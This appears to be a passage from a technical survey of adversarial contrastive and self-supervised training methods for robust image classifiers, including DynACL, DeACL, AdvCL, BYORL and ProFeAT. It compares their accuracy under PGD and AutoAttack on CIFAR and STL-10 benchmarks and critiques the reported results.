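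Milder transformations help robustness but harm the features. Luo and colleagues defined a strength *s* that ranges from 1 (the usual contrastive transformations) to 0 (only the random flip). With a standard linear probe, ACL's accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 37.62% at *s* = 1 to 41.79% at *s* = 0.5, but its clean accuracy fell. The higher figure was still 4.4 points below their supervised network. Strong transformations also hurt supervised adversarial training, so the damage does not come from the contrastive loss alone.

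They support their explanation with a bound on the test loss. Write *x*₁ to *x*ₙ for the transformed training images, ℓ for the loss, *c*(*x*, *x*ᵢ) for the cost of changing *x*ᵢ into *x*, and ρ for the largest allowed gap between the distributions of transformed and test images. The gap is a Wasserstein distance, the lowest average cost of turning one distribution into the other. For any price γ ≥ 0,

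$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{test}}[\ell(\theta;x)] \;\le\; \gamma\rho + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{x}\big\{\ell(\theta;x)-\gamma\, c(x,x_i)\big\} + \epsilon_n$$

The middle term is a softer form of adversarial training, in which the attacker may change an image by any amount but incurs a penalty of γ per unit of cost. The last term shrinks as the number of images grows. The theorem assumes a bounded loss and holds with a probability that can be set as close to 1 as desired, though a higher probability makes the last term larger.

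Luo and colleagues conclude that a large gap ρ leads to poor test performance, but an upper bound cannot establish that, since the true loss may be far below it. The bound also relates the contrastive loss on crops only to the contrastive loss on whole photographs, not to classification errors, so the step from identifying instances to classifying them remains unproved.

### DynACL

If strong transformations are needed to learn the features and mild ones to make them robust, training can use one after the other. Luo and colleagues call this method dynamic adversarial contrastive learning (DynACL). It starts from the dual-stream version of ACL and lowers the strength in steps:

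$$s(t) = 1 - \left\lfloor \frac{t}{K} \right\rfloor \frac{K}{T}$$

Here *t* is the current epoch, *T* the total number of epochs and *K* the length of a step. The brackets round down. With *T* = 1,000 and *K* = 50, the strength falls by 0.05 every 50 epochs. The loss shifts from clean to attacked views at the same time:

$$\mathcal{L}(t) = (1-w)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}} + (1+w)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}, \qquad w = \lambda\,(1-s(t))$$

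With λ at 2/3, the formulas give the following settings.

| Epochs | Strength | Smallest crop, share of image | Chance of greyscale | Weight of clean loss | Weight of attacked loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–49 | 1.00 | 10% | 20% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 500–549 | 0.50 | 55% | 10% | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| 950–999 | 0.05 | 95.5% | 1% | 0.37 | 1.63 |

DynACL raised accuracy under AutoAttack from ACL's 37.62% to 45.04%. It also uses two techniques from BYOL, a slowly averaged copy of the encoder and a target that gradients don't flow through. With neither technique, accuracy was still 44.92%, so nearly all the gain in robustness comes from the schedule. The averaged copy added about 2 points of clean accuracy.

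Robust overfitting did not appear. DynACL's accuracy under attack kept rising even over 2,000 epochs, while the supervised network eventually lost 12 points.

DynACL's mild late transformations reduce its accuracy on images damaged by noise, blur or bad weather. When Xu and colleagues tested standard linear probes on CIFAR-10 images with 15 types of such damage, ACL had 76.57% accuracy at the lowest severity and DynACL had 73.92%. They suspect that DynACL fits the look of CIFAR-10 photographs too closely because it sees them almost unaltered at the end of training.

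### Clusters as stand-in classes

The schedule changes the images, but the task is still to recognise single images. DynACL++ adds a short final stage that trains on groups of images.

1. Compute features for all training images with the normalisation statistics for clean views, which give the higher clean accuracy.
2. Sort the features into groups with k-means, an algorithm that alternates between assigning each image to the nearest of *k* centres and moving each centre to the mean of its images.
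3. Freeze the encoder, switch to the statistics for attacked views, and train a linear classifier for 10 epochs to predict each image's group.
4. Train the whole network for 25 epochs with TRADES, using the groups as class labels.

The last step is adversarial training on fixed pseudo-labels, as in the methods of Uesato et al. and Carmon et al., except that no labelled images are used to produce the pseudo-labels. The tester then fits a new linear classifier with the true labels.

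Applied to ACL without DynACL, the final stage raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 37.62% to 43.24%. Adding it to DynACL raised accuracy by only 1.4 points. The two remedies evidently address much of the same problem, even though DynACL changes the views and the final stage changes the targets.

The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack for a ResNet-18, except in the first column of figures. Luo and colleagues carried out all the tests.

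| Training | CIFAR-10, clean, standard probe | CIFAR-10, standard probe | CIFAR-10, adversarial probe | CIFAR-10, full fine-tuning | CIFAR-100, standard probe | STL-10, standard probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACL | 79.32% | 37.62% | 40.91% | 49.46% | 15.68% | 33.24% |
| DynACL | 77.41% | 45.04% | 45.72% | 50.54% | 19.25% | 46.59% |
| DynACL++ | 79.81% | 46.46% | 47.95% | 50.31% | 20.05% | 47.21% |
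| Supervised | 84.35% | 46.23% | 47.00% | 48.96% | 23.27% | 29.21% |

Luo and colleagues present the CIFAR-10 result as the first in which a self-supervised method outperforms its supervised counterpart. With the standard probe, the lead is 0.23 points, or 23 of the 10,000 test images, and clean accuracy is 4.5 points lower. The choice of settings changes the result by more than this lead. Other values of *K* gave DynACL++ between 45.77% and 45.99%, and a λ of 1 gave 46.01%, all below the supervised figure. Picking the best of several settings by robust accuracy on labelled images also makes some use of labels.

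The supervised baseline is modest because it is a small network trained with plain PGD on the original 50,000 images, while DynACL++ ends with TRADES. After TRADES fine-tuning with true labels, the supervised network reached 48.96%, 2.5 points above DynACL++ with a standard probe. The best CIFAR-10 models reach about 75%, using far more data and much larger networks.

On CIFAR-100, the supervised network leads by 3.2 points under attack and by 6.7 on clean images. Each class has only 500 training images, so the encoder has fewer examples for forming each group. On STL-10, the label-free methods are far ahead, but supervised training can use only 5,000 of the training images because the other 100,000 are unlabelled.

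The gain also holds when few labels are available. With 1% of the CIFAR-10 labels, DynACL++ reached 46.95% accuracy under AutoAttack after fine-tuning, compared with 45.65% for ACL. With 10% of the labels, the figures were 48.56% and 45.47%.

The quality of the clusters depends on the features used to form them. AdvCL, the method of Fan and colleagues, takes its clusters from an encoder pretrained on ImageNet and reached 42.57% accuracy. When Luo and colleagues replaced this encoder with one trained only on CIFAR-10, accuracy fell to 37.46%, about the same as ACL's. AdvCL also took 105 hours to train on one graphics card, compared with 30.3 hours for DynACL++.

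### False negatives

The contrastive loss works against grouping by class, because it treats every other image in the batch as a negative. ACL and DynACL use batches of 512 images. With ten equally common classes, about 51 of the 511 other images belong to the anchor's class. These are false negatives, and the loss pushes them away from the anchor.

An encoder that gave every image of a class the same features and spread the ten classes as far apart as possible would be ideal for a classifier. But the 51 false negatives contribute 102 views that match the anchor as well as its partner does, so the partner's probability cannot exceed 1/103. At a temperature of 0.1, this encoder's loss is about 4.6, while one that places all 512 images roughly at right angles to one another has a loss below 0.1. At a temperature of 0.5, the losses are much closer, at about 5.3 and 4.9. At either temperature,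 minimising the loss perfectly would scatter the images of each class. Real encoders do not scatter classes this completely, since a linear classifier on SimCLR's features gets over 90% of CIFAR-10 images right.

False negatives can also misdirect the attack. PGD moves a view mainly toward the negatives that already resemble it most, and these are often from the same class. For example, it may use much of its perturbation budget to move an image of one dog toward an image of another.

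Gupta, Akhtar and colleagues (2022) argue in *Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning Leads to Higher Adversarial Susceptibility* that false negatives make ordinary contrastive encoders easier to attack. In their account, images repel one another and spread evenly over the feature space, which leaves classes wide and close together, so a small perturbation can move an image across a class boundary. To test this, they compared SimCLR with supervised contrastive learning, a similar loss that uses labels to treat all images of a class as positives. The average distance between images of different classes was 1.98 times the average distance within a class for the supervised encoder and 1.19 times for the self-supervised one.

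They then removed likely false negatives without using labels, by dropping a negative from the loss if its similarity to the anchor exceeded a threshold. The threshold starts at 0.99, when the features are still unreliable, and falls to 0.7 as training proceeds. The table gives CIFAR-10 results for networks with no adversarial training, under AutoAttack at budgets far below the usual 8/255.

| Training | Clean | Budget 1/255 | Budget 2/255 |
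|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 92.7% | 13.7% | 4.3% |
| SimCLR without likely false negatives | 93.5% | 19.3% | 8.7% |
| Supervised contrastive | 95.5% | 24.3% | 11.5% |

Removing false negatives closed a little over half of the gap at both budgets. This is better evidence for the explanation than the comparison between supervised and self-supervised training, because switching to supervised training also turns same-class images into positives.

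False negatives are harder to find when there are more classes. *Boosting Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning with False Negative Cancellation* (Huynh and Kornblith, 2020) identified them on ImageNet with about 40% accuracy. False negatives are also much rarer on ImageNet, because with a thousand balanced classes only one negative in a thousand is false. If they were the main cause of susceptibility, contrastive encoders should be at little disadvantage on ImageNet.

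The ImageNet evidence is mixed. Under PGD at a budget of 0.25/255, Gupta and colleagues measured 10.9% accuracy for SimCLR, 28.2% for a supervised network and 32.6% for BYOL, which uses no negatives. SwAV doesn't use contrastive negatives either, but its accuracy was only 11.7%. Gupta and colleagues explain that SwAV also spreads images evenly, by sorting them into clusters of equal size. SwAV's low accuracy fits their claim about even spreading better than their claim about false negatives.

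*Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) is harder to reconcile with either claim. MoCo v3 was more robust to weak attacks than a supervised network, even though it uses InfoNCE with negatives. The supplement also includes two BYOL variants that, judging by their names, were trained with 128 and 512 images per batch. Their accuracy under weak PGD was 35.3% and 37.7%, compared with 39.6% for standard BYOL. Batch size therefore seems to affect robustness even without negatives.

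Gupta and colleagues also added their filter to adversarial training. Under AutoAttack at 8/255, it raised RoCL's accuracy from 40.8% to 43.1% and ACL's from 39.8% to 41.3%. They report these gains as 5.6% and 3.7%, which are relative to the starting accuracy. RoCL's 40.8% baseline is puzzling, since two other groups measured 26% and 28% under the same attack. A larger network may explain a little of the difference, but RoCL's accuracy in their test was only 2.8 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD, compared with 11 points lower in the test by Fan and colleagues.

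Labels do not entirely remove the problem of crowded classes. In *Enhancing Robust Representation in Adversarial Training*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2023) found that some images from different classes had features with a cosine similarity of 0.6 or more in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with labelled adversarial methods such as PGD training and TRADES.

### Pulling an image toward its attacked copy

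A successful attack creates another conflict. If PGD makes a view of one image resemble a second image, the loss pulls the clean first image toward that view, and so toward the second image, while also pushing the two images apart. Yu, Lou and colleagues (2022) call this identity confusion in *Adversarial Contrastive Learning via Asymmetric InfoNCE* and propose two changes to the loss.

The first treats attacked views as inferior positives. Ordinarily, training moves the clean and attacked views toward each other equally. Here the clean view accounts for a share α of the movement and the attacked view for the rest, so when α is 0.3, the attacked view moves more. The method raises α toward 0.5 during training as attacked views get closer to their originals. When α was fixed at 1, only the clean views moved, and the encoder collapsed, giving every image the same features. Values below 0.2 also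 hurt performance.

The second change treats attacked views as hard negatives for other images. It weights each negative pair by its similarity, so that the loss pushes hardest on an attacked view that has come close to another image. Since the closest images are often false negatives, the method subtracts an estimate of their contribution. If π is the share of images that belong to the anchor's class, then

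$$\text{average over other classes} = \frac{\text{average over all images} - \pi \cdot \text{average over own class}}{1-\pi}$$

If the average is 2.0 over all images and 6.0 over the anchor's class, and π is 0.1, the average over other classes is 1.56. The method cannot identify which images share the anchor's class, so it uses other views of the anchor's own image instead. These views are probably more similar to the anchor than a typical image of its class, so the correction may subtract too much. The value of π is a further assumption about the classes.

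The table gives results on CIFAR-10 with a standard linear probe and a 20-step PGD attack.

| Loss | RoCL: clean | RoCL: PGD | AdvCL: clean | AdvCL: PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.84% | 38.98% | 81.35% | 51.00% |
| Inferior positives | 87.63% | 41.46% | 82.37% | 52.33% |
| Hard negatives | 84.14% | 40.00% | 81.34% | 52.61% |
| Both | 85.69% | 42.96% | 83.15% | 52.65% |

On CIFAR-100, both changes together raised robust accuracy from 18.49% to 22.54% for RoCL and from 27.99% to 29.12% for AdvCL. In a separate test with AdvCL, leaving out the correction for false negatives lowered robust accuracy by 1.35 points, and leaving out the similarity weights lowered it by almost 3. These gains need confirmation under AutoAttack, especially for RoCL, whose accuracy under PGD has been a poor guide to its robustness.

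The new loss also moved negative pairs farther apart, which Yu and colleagues take as a sign that the encoder distinguishes images better. Gupta and colleagues, however, want images of the same class to be closer together. Both methods improved measured robustness and reduce how strongly the loss separates the anchor from images that are likely to share its class.

### Giving the attack a target

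Methods such as BYOL avoid false negatives because they use no negatives. But an attack on their loss can only push an example's representation away from that of the clean view. Kim, Ha and colleagues (2022), in *Effective Targeted Attacks for Adversarial Self-Supervised Learning*, show that adversarial training with such a loss works poorly. On CIFAR-10, an adversarial version of BYOL had 16.20% accuracy under PGD, and an adversarial version of SimSiam, a similar method, had 32.28%. RoCL had 42.89% in the same comparison.

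For a linear model with two classes and simplified losses, an attack that only moves a view away from its original provably produces smaller perturbations than one that also moves it toward another image. In practice, the direction of the perturbation probably matters more than its size, because PGD with signed steps tends to use most of the budget whatever the loss.

A method called TARO picks another image from the batch and moves the view toward that image's features. The training loss still uses only positive pairs. A test on CIFAR-5, presumably a five-class subset of CIFAR-10, used random targets.

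| Method | Attack | Clean | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| BYOL | Away from the clean view | 75.4% | 4.34% |
| BYOL | Toward a random image | 83.50% | 31.62% |
| SimSiam | Away from the clean view | 66.36% | 36.53% |
| SimSiam | Toward a random image | 77.08% | 47.58% |

The two rows for each method differ only in the attack, so the test isolates its effect. Clean accuracy also rose, by 8 to 11 points. With five balanced classes, about one in five random targets comes from the view's own class, and choosing targets better might avoid some of these wasted targets.

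The full version of TARO chooses the target by a combined score of similarity and entropy, to find an image that is similar to the view and easily confused with it. Similarity alone would favour images of the same class. Kim, Ha and colleagues report large gains for methods without negatives and smaller gains for contrastive methods, whose attack already has other images to move toward.

### Making the match independent of the crop

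Xu and colleagues address the first two steps of the original argument more directly. They divide an image into content, which determines its class, and style, which the random transformations change. Their method, adversarial invariant regularisation (AIR), adds a penalty when the relation between an image and its attacked view depends on the transformation.

For an image *x*, write *x*ⁱ for the view made by transformation *i*, *x̃*ⁱ for its attacked copy, and *s* for cosine similarity. The method computes

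$$q_i(x) = \frac{e^{s(x,\tilde{x}^i)/\tau}}{\sum_{k} e^{s(x_k,\tilde{x}_k^i)/\tau}} \cdot \frac{e^{s(\tilde{x}^i,x^i)/\tau}}{\sum_{k} e^{s(\tilde{x}_k^i,x_k^i)/\tau}}$$

The sums run over all images in the batch, but each term compares an image only with its own copies. The first factor is large if *x* matches its attacked view better than other images match theirs. The second factor compares the attacked view with the clean view in the same way. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the values of *q* for two different transformations. A second penalty of the same form uses only clean views, and each penalty has a weight of 0.5. Neither penalty uses other images as negatives, so AIR adds no false negatives.

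The table gives the effect on CIFAR-10 with a standard linear probe.

| Encoder | AutoAttack, without AIR | AutoAttack, with AIR | Clean, without AIR | Clean, with AIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACL | 37.39% | 38.89% | 78.27% | 80.03% |
| DynACL | 45.05% | 45.17% | 75.39% | 78.08% |
| DynACL++ | 46.46% | 46.99% | 79.81% | 81.80% |

AIR mainly improves clean accuracy. For DynACL, the gain under attack is only 0.12 points. The reported standard deviations, about 0.05, come from training the linear classifier three times on the same encoder, so they don't include the variation between pretraining runs, which may well exceed 0.12 points. On CIFAR-100, DynACL's accuracy under attack rose more, from 19.31% to 20.45%, but was still below the 23.27% of the supervised network that Luo and colleagues trained.

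Xu and colleagues also tested encoders on classes that were not in the pretraining images. A DynACL encoder pretrained on CIFAR-10 reached 11.01% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack with a standard probe, and 12.20% with AIR. One pretrained on unlabelled CIFAR-100 images reached 19.31%. The robustness learned from image identities thus depended heavily on which images the encoder had seen, even though pretraining used no labels. Adversarial fine-tuning of the whole network with CIFAR-100 labels nearly removed the difference. The encoder pretrained on CIFAR-10 then reached 24.17%, and the one pretrained on CIFAR-100 reached 24.70%.

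## Using another network's output as the target

RoCL and ACL train one network to learn useful features and keep them stable under attack at the same time. The two jobs can also be done one after the other. An ordinary self-supervised encoder assigns a vector to every image, and these vectors differ between images, so they can stand in for labels in a later round of adversarial training. *Decoupled Adversarial Contrastive Learning for Self-supervised Adversarial Robustness* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) uses this idea in a method called DeACL. The ordinary encoder is the teacher, and the encoder that learns to match its vectors is the student.

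### DeACL's loss

DeACL works as follows on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18.

1. Train the teacher with SimCLR for 1,000 epochs, without attacks, and freeze it.
2. Start the student as a copy of the teacher.
3. For each image *x*, compute the teacher's feature vector *z* on the clean image.
4. Run five steps of PGD, each of 2/255, to move the student's features for the attacked image away from *z*.
5. Update the student with the loss below, and repeat from step 3.

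$$L = \mathrm{CosSim}\big(f(x),\, z\big) + \lambda\,\mathrm{CosSim}\big(f(x_{\mathrm{adv}}),\, f(x)\big)$$

Here *f* is the student and λ is 2. Despite its name, CosSim is a loss that falls as two vectors become more alike, such as minus the cosine of the angle between them. Training minimises it, and the attack maximises CosSim(*f*(*x*_adv), *z*). Minimising plain similarity would train the student's output to point away from the teacher's. *Self-Supervised Adversarial Training via Diverse Augmented Queries and Self-Supervised Double Perturbation* (Zhang, Tang and Cao, 2024) uses plain similarity in the formula, so training has to maximise that version.

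The loss has the form of TRADES, with the teacher's vector in place of the label. The first term pulls the student's output on the clean image toward this fixed vector, and the second keeps the output stable under attack. Zhang and colleagues also tried matching the student's output on the attacked image directly to the teacher's vector, which worked less well.

They see little or no risk of collapse because the teacher's vectors differ between images, but this holds only if the student can become robust enough. Suppose the loss is minus the student's cosine to the teacher, minus λ times the cosine between the student's clean and attacked outputs, with λ = 2. Suppose also that the images fall into ten equally common groups whose teacher vectors are at right angles to one another. The best constant output has an average cosine of 0.32 with these vectors, so a constant student has a loss of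 −0.32 − 2, or −2.32. A student with a cosine of 0.9 to the teacher and 0.8 between its clean and attacked outputs has a lower loss, −2.50. If the attack reduces the second cosine to 0.6, the loss rises to −2.10, which is worse than the constant student's. A safe value of λ therefore depends on how robust the network can become, as with β in TRADES.

### Why two stages cost less than one

Self-supervised learning takes about *M* times as many training steps as supervised learning, and adversarial training takes about *N* times as much computation per step. Doing both at once therefore takes *M* × *N* times as much computation as ordinary supervised training, while doing one after the other takes about *M* + *N* times as much. Zhang and colleagues give *M* = 10 and *N* = 7 as examples, which makes the totals 70 and 17 times.

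According to Zhang, Tang and Cao, DeACL needs 100 epochs of adversarial training, while the contrastive methods need 1,000. If a step with a five-step attack takes six times as long as an ordinary one, 1,000 adversarial epochs take as long as 6,000 ordinary ones, and DeACL's two stages take as long as 1,600. The measured difference is larger. The table gives CIFAR-10 results with a standard linear probe and the training time on one graphics card, as Zhang and colleagues list them.

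| Method | AutoAttack | PGD | Clean | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoCL | 23.38% | 39.54% | 79.90% | 3.18 |
| ACL | 39.13% | 42.87% | 77.88% | 2.65 |
| AdvCL | 42.57% | 50.45% | 80.85% | 12.60 |
| DeACL | 45.31% | 53.95% | 80.17% | 0.45 |

The RoCL figure under AutoAttack looks like a copying error, since Fan and colleagues reported 28.38% alongside the same PGD and clean accuracies. DeACL is ahead with either figure, and it took about a sixth of ACL's time. Under AutoAttack, it is also more accurate than the supervised network of Fan and colleagues (42.22%), but less accurate than the better-tuned one of Luo and colleagues (46.23%). DeACL's accuracy is 8.6 points higher under PGD than under AutoAttack, compared with only 2.2 points for the supervised network of Fan and colleagues, so PGD overestimates DeACL's robustness by more.

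On CIFAR-100, DeACL's accuracy was 20.34% under AutoAttack and 52.79% on clean images. After adversarial fine-tuning of the whole network with labels, it reached 50.39% on CIFAR-10, compared with 49.77% for AdvCL and 49.27% for ACL.

In *Efficient Adversarial Contrastive Learning via Robustness-Aware Coreset Selection* (2023), Xu and colleagues, who developed AIR, found another way to save time. They train on a small subset of the images, called a coreset. Without using labels, they choose the coreset so that training on it keeps the features of clean and attacked images close together. This makes adversarial contrastive learning fast enough to be practical on ImageNet.

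### How much of the gain comes from the split?

Splitting the work also lets each stage have its own settings. Zhang and colleagues changed one setting of the second stage at a time.

| Second stage | AutoAttack | PGD | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 45.31% | 53.95% | 80.17% |
| Student starts from random weights | 44.63% | 54.06% | 79.47% |
| Weight decay of 0.000001 instead of 0.0005 | 34.77% | 40.45% | 81.88% |
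| Strong transformations of clean images only | 34.47% | 45.45% | 74.85% |
| Strong transformations of attacked images only | 7.62% | 18.36% | 79.93% |
| Strong transformations of both | 6.93% | 17.43% | 48.12% |
| Projection head added | 42.48% | 50.60% | 78.80% |
| Contrastive term added | 34.18% | 39.32% | 72.19% |

DeACL's result depends heavily on weight decay, a penalty on large weights. With the very small value common in self-supervised learning, which RoCL and ACL both use, DeACL falls to 34.77%, below ACL's 39.13%. So the split alone does not explain DeACL's advantage, and ACL might improve with a stronger penalty. Zhang and colleagues accept that tuning the older methods could help them, but point out that a single stage needs one compromise setting for both jobs and that each trial run takes much longer.

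Strong cropping and recolouring did even more damage, which is consistent with what Luo and colleagues later found for ACL. The contrastive term probably hurts because it brings back the false negatives. The teacher's vectors already keep images apart while leaving similar ones close together.

The choice of teacher made a smaller difference. The student reached 46.29% under AutoAttack with a MoCo v2 teacher, 44.14% with BYOL, 43.65% with VICReg and 41.31% with Barlow Twins. Zhang and colleagues suggest that contrastive teachers lead to more robust students. But this pattern may not hold for larger networks, because Zhang, Tang and Cao measured 47.99% for DeACL on a ResNet-34 with a SimCLR teacher and 47.67% with a BYOL teacher.

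### Clusters from an ImageNet encoder

AdvCL, which Fan and colleagues published a year before DeACL, uses a second network less directly. It keeps the contrastive loss and adds a classification task whose classes come from another encoder. The contrastive loss compares four views of each image: two random views, the attacked original, and a version that contains only fine detail. To make the last view, AdvCL uses a Fourier transform to split the image into patterns that vary slowly across it and patterns that vary quickly, then removes the slow ones. Fan and colleagues chose this view because fine detail helps networks generalise and because attackers tend to alter it. Adding it raised accuracy under PGD only from 50.19% to 50.45%.

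For the classification task, AdvCL uses an encoder pretrained on ImageNet to compute features for all the CIFAR-10 images, then clusters them five times with k-means, into 2, 10, 50, 100 and 500 groups. Each grouping gets its own linear classifier on top of the robust encoder, and supervised adversarial training uses the group numbers as labels. The final stage of DynACL++ uses the same method, but AdvCL computes the groups before it trains the robust encoder.

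ImageNet has labels, but AdvCL doesn't use them directly, because SimCLR trained the ImageNet encoder without them. Fan and colleagues also tried other encoders, and the table gives their results with a standard linear probe.

| Encoder that supplies the groups | Number of groups | PGD | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 48.89% | 77.73% |
| SimCLR on CIFAR-10 | 10 | 50.10% | 80.34% |
| SimCLR on CIFAR-10 | 100 | 49.21% | 79.52% |
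| Supervised on ImageNet | 10 | 50.16% | 78.27% |
| SimCLR on ImageNet | 10 | 50.12% | 79.93% |
| SimCLR on ImageNet | All five groupings | 50.45% | 80.85% |

With ten groups, the three encoders gave almost the same robustness. An encoder trained only on CIFAR-10 images did as well as one trained on ImageNet labels, so neither the labels nor the extra photographs seem to matter much. Knowing the number of classes may matter more, since CIFAR-10 has ten classes and ten groups did better than a hundred in each comparison. Combining five groupings avoids having to know that number.

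These are PGD results, though. In a test by Luo and colleagues, switching to a CIFAR-10 encoder lowered AdvCL's accuracy under AutoAttack by about 5 points. Their clean accuracy was also much lower, at 73.23%, than the 80.34% that Fan and colleagues got with a CIFAR-10 encoder and ten groups. Something besides the encoder probably differed between the two runs, so the 5-point drop likely overstates what ImageNet contributes.

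### A teacher that changes during training

The teacher can also improve along with the student. Gowal, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Adversarial Robustness for the Low-Label, High-Data Regime*, added an attack to BYOL and called the result BYORL. After each update of the student's weights θ, the target network's weights ξ become

$$\xi \leftarrow \tau\,\xi + (1-\tau)\,\theta$$

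with τ rising from 0.996 to 1 in the course of training. At 0.996, the target is roughly an average of the student over the last 250 updates. It computes a vector for one clean view of an image. PGD then alters the other view so that the student's prediction of this vector gets worse, and the update makes the prediction better. The two views then swap roles. Because the target is an average of past students, it becomes more robust as they do.

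Gowal and colleagues found that adding a term that compares the student's outputs for the clean and attacked views made collapse more likely. DeACL also has such a term, but its teacher is frozen, so it cannot drift toward a constant output with the student.

BYORL's main advantage is that it needs few labels. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a strong combination of attacks with a Euclidean budget of 128/255. The last column gives the best published result at the time for networks trained with all the labels. The second row adds the 500,000 unlabelled images that Carmon and colleagues had selected using the CIFAR-10 labels.

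| Unlabelled images | BYORL, 500 labels | Earlier best, all labels |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 65.43% | 69.24% |
| CIFAR-10 and 500,000 others | 75.50% | 72.91% |

With the extra images and all 50,000 labels, BYORL reached 77.61%, only 2 points more than with 500 labels. It uses the labels only to train a linear classifier, which doesn't need many. BYORL with 500 labels did at least as well as pseudo-labelling with 5,000 to 10,000. At the usual l-infinity budget of 8/255, BYORL was up to twice as accurate as pseudo-labelling when labels were scarce and a few points worse when they were plentiful.

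Adversarial training of the linear classifier made little difference, as a standard probe reached 77.09% and an adversarial one 77.61%. On an ordinary BYOL encoder, even an adversarial probe reached only 0.05%. When Gowal and colleagues fitted adversarial probes for CIFAR-100 on encoders trained on CIFAR-10, accuracy at 8/255 was 14.82% with the BYORL encoder and 7.21% with one trained with labels. On STL-10, the two encoders gave about the same accuracy.

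These results are hard to reconcile with those of Kim, Ha and colleagues, whose adversarial version of BYOL had only 16.20% accuracy under PGD. The two methods generate their attacks in much the same way. Gowal and colleagues used a larger network, 40 attack steps and, in some runs, ten times as many unlabelled images, and any of these could account for the difference. The long attacks take a lot of computation. BYORL runs 80 attack steps per image (40 on each of two views) in each of 1,000 epochs, whereas DeACL runs five in each of its 100 adversarial epochs.

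### Can a fragile teacher produce a robust student?

DeACL can use a SimCLR encoder as the teacher for a robust network even though the encoder itself has almost no robust accuracy. DeACL uses the teacher's output only on clean images and passes attacked images only through the student, so the loss doesn't depend on how far the teacher's features would move under attack.

Addepalli, Dey and Babu (2024), in *ProFeAT*, tested this on CIFAR-100 with WideResNet-34-10, a large residual network. They measured robust accuracy with GAMA, a fast attack that gives results close to AutoAttack's.

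| Teacher | Teacher, clean | Teacher, robust | Student, clean | Student, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR, no attacks, no labels | 70.85% | 0% | 50.71% | 24.63% |
| TRADES, with labels | 59.88% | 25.89% | 54.86% | 27.17% |

A student can be robust even when its teacher is completely fragile. The robustness comes from the stability term in the loss, and the teacher supplies only the arrangement of the clean images. A robust teacher still gave better results on both measures, even though its clean accuracy was 11 points lower. It had also learned from labels, so its advantage may not come from robustness alone.

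The student of the fragile teacher lost 20 points of clean accuracy, probably because some of the teacher's features depend on details that a small perturbation can erase. Suppose the teacher tells two kinds of animal apart by the fine texture of their fur, and a change of 8/255 can remove that texture. No student can then satisfy both terms of the loss on images of these animals. A student that uses the texture can match the teacher on clean photographs but will fail under attack. One that ignores it will be stable, but its features for the two animals will be closer together than the teacher's.

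Wrong features are a more serious problem than fragile ones. If the teacher gives a photograph of a cat features similar to those of dogs, the student learns a stable mistake, as it would from a wrong pseudo-label. But the mistake is easier to correct in a vector of several hundred numbers than in a single class, because a linear classifier trained with true labels may still identify the cat from some other combination of features.

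Students can also correct some of their teacher's errors. Addepalli and colleagues trained a student without attacks to match a supervised teacher that had 69.96% accuracy, and the student reached 71.73%. In their adversarial runs, no student came close to the SimCLR teacher's clean accuracy, so the teacher's errors were probably not the main limit. A more direct test would split the test images by whether a linear classifier on the teacher's features gets them right, and measure the student's robust accuracy on each part.

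### What a projection head changes

Addepalli and colleagues noticed that DeACL falls behind supervised training on large networks, which they attribute to a mismatch of aims. SimCLR trains the teacher to recognise individual images, while the student is meant to separate classes and resist attacks. If the student copies the teacher's features too closely, it also copies the emphasis on individual images. They therefore add a projection head to the student and compare the networks after the head, so the student's features before it can differ from the teacher's.

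They first showed the effect without attacks, again on CIFAR-100, with a SimCLR teacher that had 70.85% accuracy. The student without a head matched the teacher's features with a cosine of 0.94, but a linear classifier on its features reached only 64.90%. With a head, the cosine was 0.92 after the head and 0.19 before it. A linear classifier on the features before the head reached 73.14%, higher than the teacher's accuracy, while one on the head's output reached 64.67%, about the same as for the student without a head. Chen and colleagues found that SimCLR's own head has a similar effect.

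In adversarial training, adding only a head with random starting weights raised the student's clean accuracy from 50.71% to 57.51% but lowered its robust accuracy from 24.63% to 24.10%. The complete method, ProFeAT, makes three more changes. It uses the teacher's own head, frozen, on both networks. It applies the loss both before and after the head, because splitting its two terms between these places led to collapse or to a network without robustness. It also transforms the student's images strongly and the teacher's mildly.

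Write *T* and *S* for the outputs of teacher and student, *x̃* for the attacked image, and let *k* stand for the place where the comparison happens, before or after the head. The loss for one image is

$$L = -\frac{1}{2}\sum_{k}\Big[\cos\big(T_k(x),\, S_k(x)\big) + \beta\cos\big(S_k(x),\, S_k(\tilde{x})\big)\Big]$$

The attack lowers both the cosine similarity between student and teacher after the head and the cosine similarity between the student's clean and attacked features before the head. All results in the next table, including those for the supervised networks, are for standard linear probes. The DeACL rows use the same teachers as ProFeAT.

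| Network and training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, TRADES | 83.74% | 47.60% | 59.07% | 23.14% |
| ResNet-18, DeACL | 80.05% | 48.15% | 51.53% | 21.91% |
| ResNet-18, ProFeAT | 81.68% | 47.02% | 53.47% | 22.61% |
| WideResNet-34-10, TRADES | 85.50% | 51.59% | 59.87% | 25.72% |
| WideResNet-34-10, DeACL | 83.83% | 48.85% | 52.92% | 23.82% |
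| WideResNet-34-10, ProFeAT | 87.62% | 51.95% | 61.08% | 26.81% |

On the large network, ProFeAT slightly outperforms TRADES on every measure. On the small network, it is worse than TRADES on every measure and less robust than DeACL on CIFAR-10. This is consistent with the DeACL experiment in which adding a head made a ResNet-18 worse. With the large network on CIFAR-10, accuracy under PGD exceeds accuracy under AutoAttack by 2.6 points for ProFeAT and 8.2 points for DeACL, so accuracy under PGD is a more reliable measure of robustness for ProFeAT than for DeACL.

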